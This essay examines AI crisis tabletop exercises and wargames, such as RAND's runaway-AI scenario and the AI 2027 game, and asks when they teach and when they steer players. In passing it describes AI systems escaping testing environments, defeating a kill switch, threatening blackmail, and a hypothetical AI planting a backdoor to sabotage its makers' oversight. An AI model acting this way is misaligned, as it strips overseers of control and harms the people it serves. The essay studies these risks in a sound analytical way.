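# AI Crisis Exercises as Advocacy Tools and the Charge of Alarmism

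## What AI crisis exercises are and who runs them

An AI crisis exercise is a simulated emergency caused by advanced artificial intelligence. A dozen or so people take roles, such as secretary of state or head of an AI company, and work out how to respond. Armed forces and emergency managers have rehearsed wars and disasters this way for decades. In the 2020s, think tanks, university researchers, AI safety groups, governments and AI companies began doing the same for AI. People disagree about whether the players learn something or just reach a conclusion the organisers had already chosen.

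### From invitation to after-action report

The simplest form is the tabletop exercise, a guided discussion in which people take roles and decide how to respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, ran four sessions of one, beginning in spring 2025. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack turns out to be the work of runaway AI agents.

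An exercise starts with a sponsor, which pays for, commissions or hosts it. RAND sponsored this one itself, using its income and gifts. The team first invited current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI, then officials from agencies with security duties that AI might affect, and then people whom other invitees or RAND's own AI experts recommended. Participants needed no preparation and spent two hours on the exercise.

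The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. RAND asked only for light role-play: players represented their department's interests but didn't have to imitate anyone who had run it. An expert briefed the group on a crisis in the near future, and the players asked questions and debated objectives and options. A second briefing then described how the crisis had worsened, the kind of new information that exercise planners call an inject. After the second round, the facilitator asked the players to revisit their first answers, and some groups also discussed what might have prevented the crisis.

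The debrief is the closing discussion in which players say what they learned. Disaster planners in the United States hold one immediately after play. Under *Hot Wash*, FEMA's short guidance, a facilitator keeps it brief and players fill in feedback forms that help with the written report. Two wargaming specialists, Panda and Reddie (2026), call the debrief essential in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that the value of a game played only once or twice lies as much in how and why players reached their decisions as in the decisions themselves.

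The last step is the after-action report, in which the organisers describe what happened and what follows from it. RAND's notetakers recorded what the players asked for, along with the capabilities and plans that the discussion implied they would need. Analysts then compared notes across the four sessions. The finished report therefore mixes the players' views with the analysts' interpretation of them, and readers cannot always tell which is which.

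In a wargame, by contrast, the players' decisions change what happens next. There are often opposing sides, and somebody has to adjudicate, deciding what each move leads to by rules, dice or their own judgement. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a game about powers racing to build advanced AI. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. RAND's team writes its scenario beforehand and needs much less adjudication. The distinction is not sharp, though. Under the official US definitions in FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, an advanced tabletop also incorporates the players' decisions as the story unfolds, and the designers of a game may script its consequences in advance. Organisers also use the terms loosely, and RAND has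 called the same sessions both exercises and games.

In both formats, the organisers take an event as given and ask what people would do, whereas a forecaster estimates how likely the event is or when it will come. Rich Girven, who works on RAND's series, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Playing through a two-hour scenario about a runaway AI gives participants no new evidence that one is coming.

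A drill is narrower still, with one organisation practising one function, such as an evacuation, to see whether it can carry out a procedure it already has. RAND's players wanted a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down, but they indicated that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one, so there was no procedure to drill yet.

### Loss of control

Many of these exercises concern loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a professor in February 2023 that it could blackmail and ruin him, it was acting against Microsoft's wishes, but this was not loss of control because the company soon reined it in. Using an obedient AI model to break into a bank is misuse, not loss of control, because the system is doing what its user asks.

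Nobody has a full-scale AI crisis to study, only real failures much smaller than those the exercises depict. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, a news story from October 2026, mentions OpenAI models that escaped their testing environments and a rogue agent that a "kill switch" failed to stop.

Students of nuclear strategy have the same difficulty. Panda and Reddie point out that these researchers have no nuclear war between states to observe, so they have long used games to see how people reason in a crisis. The parallel is limited because the designer of a nuclear game knows roughly what the weapons can do, whereas the designer of a loss-of-control game also has to make up the adversary's abilities and motives. In Panda and Reddie's view, wargames provide information about human judgement under pressure, so a researcher who watches officials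 struggle with a fictional rogue AI can learn a good deal about the officials but almost nothing about AI.

Smith and colleagues concede that nobody knows what form a loss of control would take. They chose the subject anyway because people often describe the potential risk as very large. That is a fair reason to rehearse, though it relies on other people's claims about the danger.

### The organisers and their players

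RAND's Day After AGI series is named after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person, though the exact definition is disputed. By autumn 2025 Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds. Only some of them deal with loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten others, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident.

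The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might escape human control, has built a game that others can host. In the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* offered by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, play begins in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. Players take the parts of the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and others. A European session advertised on Meetup began in spring 2027 instead, with each month of the story lasting ten minutes.

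Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed the exercise Intelligence Rising. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, they wanted to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions about AI. The exercise comes in five versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years.

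The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held its simulation on 8 April 2025, on the sidelines of a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), published by the institute, describes how participants first went through its research on AI risks. They then played the CIA, the State Department, other American agencies or foreign actors such as China, and received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. Later updates included signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and word that China might have discovered AGI. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for the situation and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every contingency. The institute concluded that current crisis-response models may not be equipped for such fast and ambiguous threats,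 and said the results would inform its research on loss of control and human oversight. It did not publish the number of players or the choices they made, so outsiders cannot check how it reached this conclusion from the exercise.

Groups that promote AI safety also run these exercises, and they don't have to design their own. The Montréal group, for example, hosts a game made by someone else. *Rehearsing the Future*, a forum post in favour of tabletop exercises, describes the format's spread from militaries and policy elites to classrooms, nonprofits and start-ups as a gain. This spread also means that the person running the game may be a campaigner.

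Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately planning for the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an October report by the news site Axios. Axios reported that the planning centres on educating members of Congress and that the executives hope to shape the laws lawmakers would consider afterwards. OpenAI replied that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

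Many of the players are not officials. RAND's four sessions on runaway AI had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the 17 officials were in the same session, while another session had one official and nine junior analysts among its twelve players. Smith and colleagues wanted a broad mix because nobody knows whose experience will matter. But they also favoured people with an interest in AI policy, and what alarms such players may not alarm an official who has never thought much about the subject. The twelve players of Intelligence Rising in Paris were former officials, academics and AI researchers.

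### Governments and legislators

At least two countries' governments have held their own exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor, told TIME that in 2022 he began a scenario-planning process across the US government for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among others, met in the White House Situation Room and played out likely American and Chinese moves. The details remain classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

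The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has been more open about its exercises, which cover a more ordinary subject. In June 2024 it brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft building in Virginia for four hours to practise a joint response to a security incident involving an AI system. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists two exercises, both about security incidents rather than an AI that nobody could stop.

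Canada has come closer to the extreme cases. In spring 2025 the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted a day of scenarios for people from government, academia and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately but calls its findings preliminary. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, a policy paper of August 2026, leaves out that caveat and says the exercise "concluded" that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years.

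Legislators have joined at least one related event. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) convened Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, two Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, with experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere to discuss how Washington could prepare for misuse, proliferation and loss of control. A convening is less structured than an exercise because it doesn't require assigned roles or an unfolding scenario.

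### What an exercise can be for

An organiser may want to teach the players, explore a problem, test a plan or win support for a cause, and often has more than one of these aims. The aims differ in who benefits. Teaching benefits the players. Exploring a problem benefits researchers, such as those at RAND who study which judgements, capabilities and plans officials turn to during an exercise. Testing benefits the plan's owner, and the CISA exercises, in which agencies and companies practised responding together, come closest to this type. An organiser seeking support hopes to gain an ally.

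Panda and Reddie sort wargames into those that educate or train and those that answer a question. Neither category covers games meant to win support. American exercise doctrine comes closer, since the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) says a tabletop can be used to "achieve changes in perceptions" about plans, policies or procedures. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris game, told TIME he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". Whether that change in perception is teaching or recruiting depends on whether things can go wrong that fast, which people disagree about.

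Critics can bring two charges against these exercises. The first is alarmism, or fearmongering. By acting out a catastrophe that nobody has shown to be likely, organisers frighten officials and warn of the danger more strongly than the evidence and the stakes justify. The second is that the exercises promote a policy agenda. On this view, the organisers or their sponsors choose a policy beforehand and use the session to present it as something experienced officials worked out for themselves, which amounts to disguised lobbying. Much of the published criticism is about warnings of AI risk in general and doesn't mention exercises. For example, TIME reports that investors on the "tech right" saw talk of existential risk from AI as a thinly veiled excuse for censoring the technology, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told the magazine that most people in the Trump administration thought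 the idea of an AI rapidly improving itself "overblown".

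## What separates teaching from steering

Both charges assume that a fair exercise differs from a rigged one. The complaint is about steering, which means arranging an exercise so that players reach a chosen conclusion whatever they think or do. Changing players' minds isn't steering in itself, since a good lesson does that too. Philosophers have worked on much the same problem in classrooms, hospitals and advertising, and their definitions make it possible to judge an exercise without guessing what its organisers want.

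### Teaching, persuasion, manipulation and indoctrination

People can learn false things from experience, and a rigged game is as much an experience as a fair one. A contributor to Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* is therefore too quick to call wargames "inherently educational, because the players learn from experience". The American philosopher Israel Scheffler set a higher standard in *The Language of Education* (1960), arguing that a teacher must at some point submit to the pupil's own judgement and answer the pupil's demand for reasons. By that standard, teaching means helping people understand something while leaving them able to ask why and to disagree.

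In open persuasion, the persuader admits to wanting a particular result. A barrister wants the jury to acquit, and the jury can weigh her reasons. Todd (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Manipulation*, separates manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, and finds it morally troubling in ways that rational persuasion is not. An organiser who tells players she wants a licensing law for AI, and then argues for one, is doing nothing underhand.

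Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who has failed to change Tonya's plans by giving her reasons and turns to other tactics. He might exaggerate the drawbacks of her plan, heighten one of her fears about it, or put her in an emotional state that makes his own plan seem more fitting than it is. Critics who accuse an AI exercise of fearmongering are accusing its organisers of using tactics like these.

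Philosophers disagree about what makes such tactics manipulative. Some have said that manipulation bypasses reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising to do, but by that definition Irving isn't manipulating Tonya, since she keeps reasoning while he influences her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which its targets don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Their definition fits a loaded scenario better than it fits nagging, which everyone notices. Radim Belohrad therefore defines manipulation by a hidden intention instead. Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery or as pressure. For judging exercises, it is enough to define manipulation roughly as influence that bypasses or distorts people's judgement, typically because the influencer hides what he is doing or why.

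Robert Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own standards, in an account that Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers the most significant of recent efforts. Roughly, a person manipulates others by deliberately giving them beliefs, desires or emotions that he thinks are wrong for the situation. On this view, a campaigner who sincerely believes that AI may kill everyone, and terrifies officials accordingly, is not manipulating them, but a cynic who runs the identical session is. That seems right about blame, but it does little to help the officials, who leave both sessions equally frightened and with equally few reasons for their fear.

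Indoctrination concerns how people hold a belief as well as how they came by it. Ivan Snook argued in *Indoctrination and Education* (1972) that teachers indoctrinate when they teach something with the intention that pupils believe it regardless of the evidence. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, writing in 2009, put more weight on closed-mindedness, so a well-meaning teacher could indoctrinate without intending to. A single exercise lasting a couple of hours is unlikely to indoctrinate officials, who go back to offices where colleagues disagree with them and new evidence keeps arriving. Manipulation is the more realistic worry. Indoctrination would better describe a movement whose members replay the same scenario for years and hear no other view.

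### Three tests for an exercise

The opposite-conclusion test asks whether a reasonable player could leave believing the opposite of what the organisers believe. If a session would produce the same belief whatever players thought or did, then evidence and argument aren't what produces it. The test shouldn't apply to settled questions. A teacher who makes sure that no pupil leaves an arithmetic lesson believing that seven eights are 54 isn't indoctrinating anyone. The British philosopher Robert Dearden, and later Michael Hand, proposed that a question is open when people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. In this sense, how likely loss of control is and what governments should do about it are open questions, while whether one infected computer can attack another is settled.

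An exercise can have a fixed plot and still leave its conclusion open. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes the International Crisis War Game, in which teams playing a national security cabinet face a scripted adversary. A team's actions in the first round don't affect the second, but each team still makes its own decisions about nuclear weapons, which are what the researchers want to measure. Conversely, an organiser can offer players a story with a dozen branches that all end in the same disaster.

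An exercise passes the disclosure test if players find out what was assumed and who decided it, including how capable the AI is, what it is trying to do and which countermeasures will fail. Injects work partly by surprise, so an organiser can keep the plot secret during play and explain the assumptions at the debrief, while players are still deciding what they have learned. If the organiser never explains them, players can't tell which parts of the exercise reflect the real world and which were only written into the script.

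An exercise passes the reasons test if it changes minds by means that players can examine. If an official comes out wanting an emergency power to shut down data centres, she has a reason if she can explain that three agencies in the exercise each waited for another to act. She can then check whether the real agencies would wait too. If she only remembers feeling dread, she has nothing to check. An exercise can frighten players and still pass, because fear of a real danger can be reasonable. It fails when the fear goes further than any reason the player could give for it.

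### Some hard cases

A fire drill teaches only one response, but it is ordinary training because people should clearly leave a burning building, everyone knows what the drill is for, and anyone can ask why the lift is out of bounds. The same format becomes a problem when the right response is still an open question. An organiser who has officials practise switching off data centres, as though that response were equally well established, has skipped the argument about whether they should.

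A pilot can't argue with a flight simulator either. She learns its assumptions about how an aircraft behaves by practising on it. This is acceptable because engineers check simulators against measurements from real aircraft, so a pilot who doubts a response can ask for the data. Simulator training can still mislead. In November 2001 an American Airlines Airbus crashed in New York, killing 265 people, after the first officer's excessive rudder movements tore off the tail fin. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that one of the airline's simulator exercises could have given him an exaggerated view of wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind another aircraft. His instructors weren't lobbying for anything and appear to have overstated the danger in good faith, so neither a search for hidden motives nor Noggle's account of manipulation would have caught the problem. The organisers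 of an AI crisis exercise have no comparable measurements to check it against, so they have more reason than simulator makers to tell players which parts are guesses.

Assigning someone a role doesn't dictate what they believe. In a moot court, law students argue an imaginary case on whichever side the organisers assign, and a student can still go home thinking the other side was right, having just heard its best case. In RAND's format, every player sits on the same crisis committee, so nobody has the job of arguing that the alarm is false, or that the drastic response would do more harm than the AI. An organiser could easily add that role.

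A salesman who tips dirt on a carpet and vacuums it up is persuading openly, and customers discount what they see because they know he wants their money. But if he picked the only kind of dirt his machine can lift, he has failed the disclosure test, however plain his purpose. A customer can ask him to try the vacuum on her own carpet. Players in a crisis exercise can similarly ask the facilitator to rerun the last turn with a less capable AI or a quicker government. A refusal might only mean that time is short. If the facilitator agrees and lets the result stand, players have a way to find out how much of the disaster depended on the settings.

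One AI game with two different hosts is harder to judge. The AI Futures Project lets others host its game, so a safety group and an AI company could each run it with the same roles, rules and script. If the sessions are otherwise identical, the opposite-conclusion and reasons tests must give both the same result. Under Noggle's account, one host might still be at fault and the other not, depending on which of them believes the scenario. The hosts could also differ in what they disclose. Players who know that the safety group wants stricter laws, or that the company wants Congress to see it as indispensable in an emergency, know which assumptions to examine first.

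Two hosts would seldom run an exercise identically, though. They choose the guests, opening remarks and debrief questions, and they can draw different lessons from the same play in their after-action reports. The host's identity is a good reason to examine these choices closely, but it isn't evidence of steering by itself.

### The dispute at RAND

Researchers at RAND argued over much of this in 1964, when the subject was nuclear crises. According to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post, Robert Levine, William Jones and the economist Thomas Schelling, who later won the Nobel prize, circulated drafts about the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games through RAND's internal mail. Levine, who contributed "Crisis Games for Adults", had the exchange reprinted in Levine, Schelling and Jones's *Crisis games 27 years later* (1991) because he thought the issues were still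 relevant. He knew the method at first hand, since a RAND memorandum that recommended crisis gaming as a research technique lists him as a player.

Levine argues, as A Horse of Peas summarises it in another post, that players spend hours inside one scenario and none inside the alternatives. The one they played becomes more real to them, and they begin to treat a plausible event as a probable one. Schelling's case for games is compatible with this, because he never valued them as a guide to how likely anything was. That is a sound defence for researchers, but a weaker one for an organiser whose players go back to work in government with an inflated sense of the odds.

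Levine also objected to "ersatz history", because scenarios depart a long way from present events, and to "ersatz people", because players don't share the characteristics of the leaders they stand in for. He thought the resulting biases spoiled games even as a source of ideas worth investigating. Jones answered the objection about history by suggesting that a designer could start from current news and add only future equipment. He expected that quarrels such as the Arab-Israeli conflict and the dispute between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus would probably persist, and they did. This approach works less well for loss of control, where the future equipment is the adversary and the news offers only small precedents.

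The objection about people also applies to current exercises. The RAND session that included only one official is weak evidence of how a cabinet would behave. RAND staff studied this problem in the 1960s. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, compared the quality and number of decisions in three gaming experiments with those in real crises, and looked at whether violence escalated differently.

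Levine's last worry was that if organisers word a game's result so that it could pass for a confirmed policy conclusion, there is "a substantial chance that it will be so read". PolicyEd, the Hoover Institution's educational site, gives a reason to think he was right. It says games can be compelling evidence for policymakers because they are such a strong experience. RAND's history shows how misleading a single result can be. In the 1950s, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), its mathematicians and social scientists each built games about the Cold War. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. A general who had read about only one set of games would have come away with a firm and possibly wrong idea of what leaders do in a nuclear crisis.

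Levine concluded that researchers should give up gaming as a tool. Schelling replied that games can do things no analyst can do alone. He defined a game narrowly, as having at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows the other's plans. He held that people misread each other, bluff, threaten and wonder what the other side has already done only under these conditions, and that no single person or cooperating team could produce this. He repeated the point in a 1987 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), where he wrote that however hard someone thinks, he can't "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him".

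This defence applies to only some AI crisis exercises. Players in RAND's sessions form one committee and face a scenario written in advance, which makes them the kind of cooperating team that Schelling thought insufficient. Intelligence Rising, where rival powers race each other, is much closer to what he had in mind.

Another of Schelling's arguments does carry over to a single committee. Someone who hides a face in a picture can't judge how hard it is to find, because he already knows where it is, so he has to show the picture to someone else. In the same way, a designer who knows that an AI caused the blackout can learn from a room of officials how long it takes anyone to suspect it, but not if the briefing gives the answer away. The same problem limits disclosure, because designers can disclose only the assumptions they notice, and the ones they have held longest are the hardest to notice.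 That is a good reason to have a sceptic read the scenario before anyone plays it.

Saying that a game isn't a forecast doesn't fully answer Levine either. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) counts knowledge as valid only if it matches the real environment well enough to help solve problems there. He argues that because most wargames look to the future, their predictive value matters, even though experienced gamers protest that games don't predict. Girven's "not prediction but preparedness" has the same problem, because preparations made in a game are useful only if the eventual crisis resembles the game.

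RAND has at least once checked a game against what later happened. The game was a planning exercise that RAND played six times in 1962. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) compares its ten-year American and Soviet forces with the real ones. The main reasons for the differences included policy changes and new technology that nobody had foreseen. The comparison was worth making even though RAND had meant the game for orientation, not forecasting. Organisers of AI games whose scenarios begin in 2027 or 2028 will soon be able to make a similar comparison.

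### Whether rules can make an argument

Levine was writing about games that mislead people unintentionally. The American game designer Ian Bogost has described how a designer can deliberately, and respectably, shape what players conclude. In *Persuasive Games* (2007) he coined the term procedural rhetoric for the use of processes to persuade. Instead of stating a claim as an essayist would, a game designer builds rules under which the claim comes true and lets the player discover it. One of his examples is a satirical game about McDonald's, in which the player runs the business from the pasture to the boardroom. It is hard to stay in profit without felling rainforest, feeding the cattle dubious additives and bribing officials. By trying to win, players work out for themselves that the fast-food industry is corrupt.

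Adjudication can do the same in an AI game. When the moderator in Paris ruled that blocking chip exports made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, he made a contestable claim about foreign policy, but the American team encountered it as a fact of the game. Players find such claims harder to dispute than a sentence in a report, partly because the players seem to have caused the result themselves. But a rule can be easier to examine than a speech if the organiser shows it to people. For example, a rule that export controls raise the risk of invasion by a fixed amount is precise enough for an expert to call wrong. Procedural rhetoric is open persuasion when its rules are visible, and it becomes manipulation when players can't find out that there was a rule.

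Miguel Sicart, a game scholar in Copenhagen, thinks this approach overrates designers. In *Against Procedurality* (2011) he objects that it puts a game's meaning in its rules and leaves players only to activate it. He argues that play is personal and often disobedient, and that players bring their own values and make their own meaning. People who run serious games have seen this happen. Reddie and colleagues found that players of their nuclear game SIGNAL took the large country at the top of the map for Russia and the region to its west for Europe, though the map had no such labels. A Horse of Peas describes a 2009 crisis game at the University of Kentucky in which journalism students played the world's press. They interviewed the other players and published stories as events unfolded, so the students wrote part of the game.

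Sicart is right that rules can't guarantee a conclusion. An official who thinks the scenario is silly can play along for two hours and leave thinking so, but the organisers may still have tried to steer him and failed. Players can interpret an outcome however they like, but if the rules never let a cautious response succeed, they will never see one succeed. Leaving the interpretation to players doesn't make it sounder either, because the meaning they bring with them may be a stereotype, as it was for SIGNAL's players.

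### Whether every exercise steers

Organisers can reply that every scenario needs assumptions, so every exercise steers, and singling out exercises about AI is unfair. Every scenario does need assumptions. Reddie and colleagues treat simplification as unavoidable, because a game as complicated as the world would be unplayable and would isolate nothing. A Horse of Peas recounts a 1974 observation by H. A. DeWeerd, an expert on scenarios at RAND, that designers often start from the crisis they want and then fill in events that could lead to it.

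But the conclusion doesn't follow. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, have argued similarly that because a surgeon must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, choosing one deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. Some influence is inevitable, but that doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it. The example doesn't show that every deliberate choice of framing is wrong, either. Few patients would feel cheated by a surgeon who gave both figures, even though the surgeon chose which to put first.

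The difference lies in how the organiser uses the scenario's assumption. RAND assumed a runaway AI and asked what officials would want to have ready. Its finding that they lacked a plan doesn't depend on how likely a runaway AI is. An organiser who assumes a runaway AI and then reports that the exercise demonstrated the danger of runaway AI has presented an assumption as a finding. Readers can often catch this by comparing the scenario's opening page with the report's conclusions.

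Assumptions also differ in size. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future", in which a scenario departs as little as possible from existing technology and politics while still offering a new idea. The rule is sensible, but the size of a departure depends on when the scenario is written. A story about AI models escaping their testing environment would have needed a bold assumption in 2020, but by October 2026 this was in the news. A story in which governments have human-level AI next year would still need one.

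Where organisers can't avoid an assumption, they can vary it. For a game on cyber conflict, Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano gave players one of four briefing packets, which varied whether a cyberattack set off the crisis and whether players could respond in kind. More than 250 people took part, so the researchers could see what difference these assumptions made. Most groups running an AI exercise for a dozen guests couldn't match that, but they could run the exercise twice with two different AIs.

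A series of scenarios can steer even if each one is defensible. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, whom Montgomery and Nelson cite, pointed out that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely way for a war to start. Although each scenario was fair to study, together they gave planners a picture of nuclear war in which speed mattered most, and she argued that this emphasis raised the risk of an accidental launch. RAND's current AI series mixes loss of control with other crises. Every exercise needs assumptions, but that doesn't explain why a group would stage only scenarios in which an AI escapes.

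## How design choices can settle the result before play begins

Before play begins, the organisers decide what goes wrong, when it happens and who is in the room. They usually also write each player's role, the bad news that will arrive during play, a list of possible responses and the closing questions. Any of these choices can settle what players conclude, even if the organisers make it in good faith. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is a useful example because Smith and colleagues published a detailed account of how they built and ran it.

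The exercise has two turns and lasts two hours. In turn 1, players learn of a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that run water and power supplies, and a fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to advise the president. Turn 2 takes place a week later, when players receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking control of factories, and their goals are unknown. RAND ran the exercise four times in two months, making small changes to sharpen the discussion.

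### The premise and the date

Smith and colleagues write that they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control". They saw it as closely related to the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, since a rogue AI would at first have to act through computer networks, so one scenario could cover both. This explanation lets readers of the report see where the premise came from, but it is less clear whether the players heard it too.

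The premise determines who the culprit is, and the players' advice to prepare early also depends partly on how much damage the designers let the AI do. In turn 2, the agents have spread so far that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, so they stressed what the country should build beforehand. If the designers had confined the agents to one company's servers, the same players might have decided that existing cyber defenders could cope.

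The best remedy is a rival scenario, preferably by an outside designer who doubts the danger. A designer who thinks runaway agents would be easy to contain could write a version in which they are, and the organisers could run both versions with similar players. RAND plans smaller changes to future runs, in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly or may start with better-protected infrastructure. This could show which preparations help, though every version would still assume that the attack happens.

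Some organisers introduce the premise before the session starts. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance recommends *AI 2027*, the story its game is based on, as background reading. A player who has read it arrives with one detailed future already in mind. Organisers could easily add a critic's reply to the reading list.

RAND sets its games 12 to 18 months in the future because AI is improving so quickly that the team wanted to explore a near-term crisis. Players assume that politics, technology and the country's weak points are much as they are now, except where the scenario says otherwise. So in the scenario, AI has advanced sharply while the defences against it have barely changed. The near date also rules out some reasonable responses, such as waiting for better evidence or funding ten years of research.

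The published summary dates the Los Angeles attack even earlier, to late 2025 or early 2026, within about a year of the first session. That date has passed without an attack on anything like this scale. This doesn't discredit the exercise, which was never a forecast, but a player in spring 2025 could not tell whether the date was reasonable. Organisers could run the same story with two dates, one next year and one a decade away. They could also replace the date with a description of what an AI would have to be able to do before the story could begin, which would give players a claim they can argue about.

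### The guest list

RAND's four groups were very different from one another.

| Session | Current or former officials | Analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 33 | 50 |

Smith and colleagues report in how many of the four sessions players wanted something, but not in which ones. Readers therefore can't tell whether the eleven officials in session 4 wanted the same things as the mostly junior analysts in session 3. Agreement between the two groups would be good evidence that the findings don't depend on who was invited, while disagreement would be the most interesting result of the exercise.

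Running more sessions won't correct a biased choice of players. In War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, a group of wargamers make this point about games played by AI models. They compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong answer. Human players vary more than copies of one model do, but people from the same professional network may share assumptions that no number of sessions will reveal.

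Organisers can reserve seats for people who doubt the premise and for people whose departments would have to deal with the consequences of a drastic response. RAND's players included some of the second group, from the Treasury and Commerce departments. Players also asked what their emergency measures would do to the economy. Whoever organisers invite, they should report each group's results separately.

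### Role briefs

A role brief tells a player who she is and what she wants, and one line in it can change a game. A War on the Rocks article describes wargames in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. In the first game, the models set their own aims and avoided war, though they made some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides still backed down. In the third, the designers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models launched nuclear weapons. The designers suspect that the objectives in a game matter more than the models' tendencies, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't rule out other explanations.

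The AI Futures Project's game has a role for the AI itself. Groups can fill in a form on the project's *About Us* page and either run the game themselves or have the project run it. In the Montréal version, a turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of the story. Players do what their characters would realistically do, and a facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world. The facilitator also rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain.

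A dice roll also sets the AI player's goals, as Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the part, describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. The goals can match what the AI's makers intended, differ from it, or combine the two. This is fairer than making the AI hostile every time, since the designers don't know what a real AI would want.

Using dice to decide whether the AI is hostile can still bias the result, because somebody has to choose the odds. If four faces of a six-sided die produced a hostile AI, about two-thirds of sessions would feature one, however wisely people played. A host who reported that the AI turned on humanity in most games would only be describing the die. To address this, organisers should show players the odds before the roll, let them argue for different ones, and report the results for friendly and hostile AIs separately.

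Having a human play the AI creates another problem. Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one would probably make better plans than his. One reader of *AI 2027* objected that the AI in the story would have sabotaged its makers' plans to rein it in, for example by planting a backdoor in the company's network. An author replied that nobody had tried this in the project's wargames, but added that the players might have lacked imagination. The caveat is right, because the players' failure to think of a strategy is weak evidence about what a cleverer player would do.

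One player has compared two of these games. In one, the American leadership was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expected in real life. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent power, and it refused to accept American dominance in AI. Everyone else acted roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

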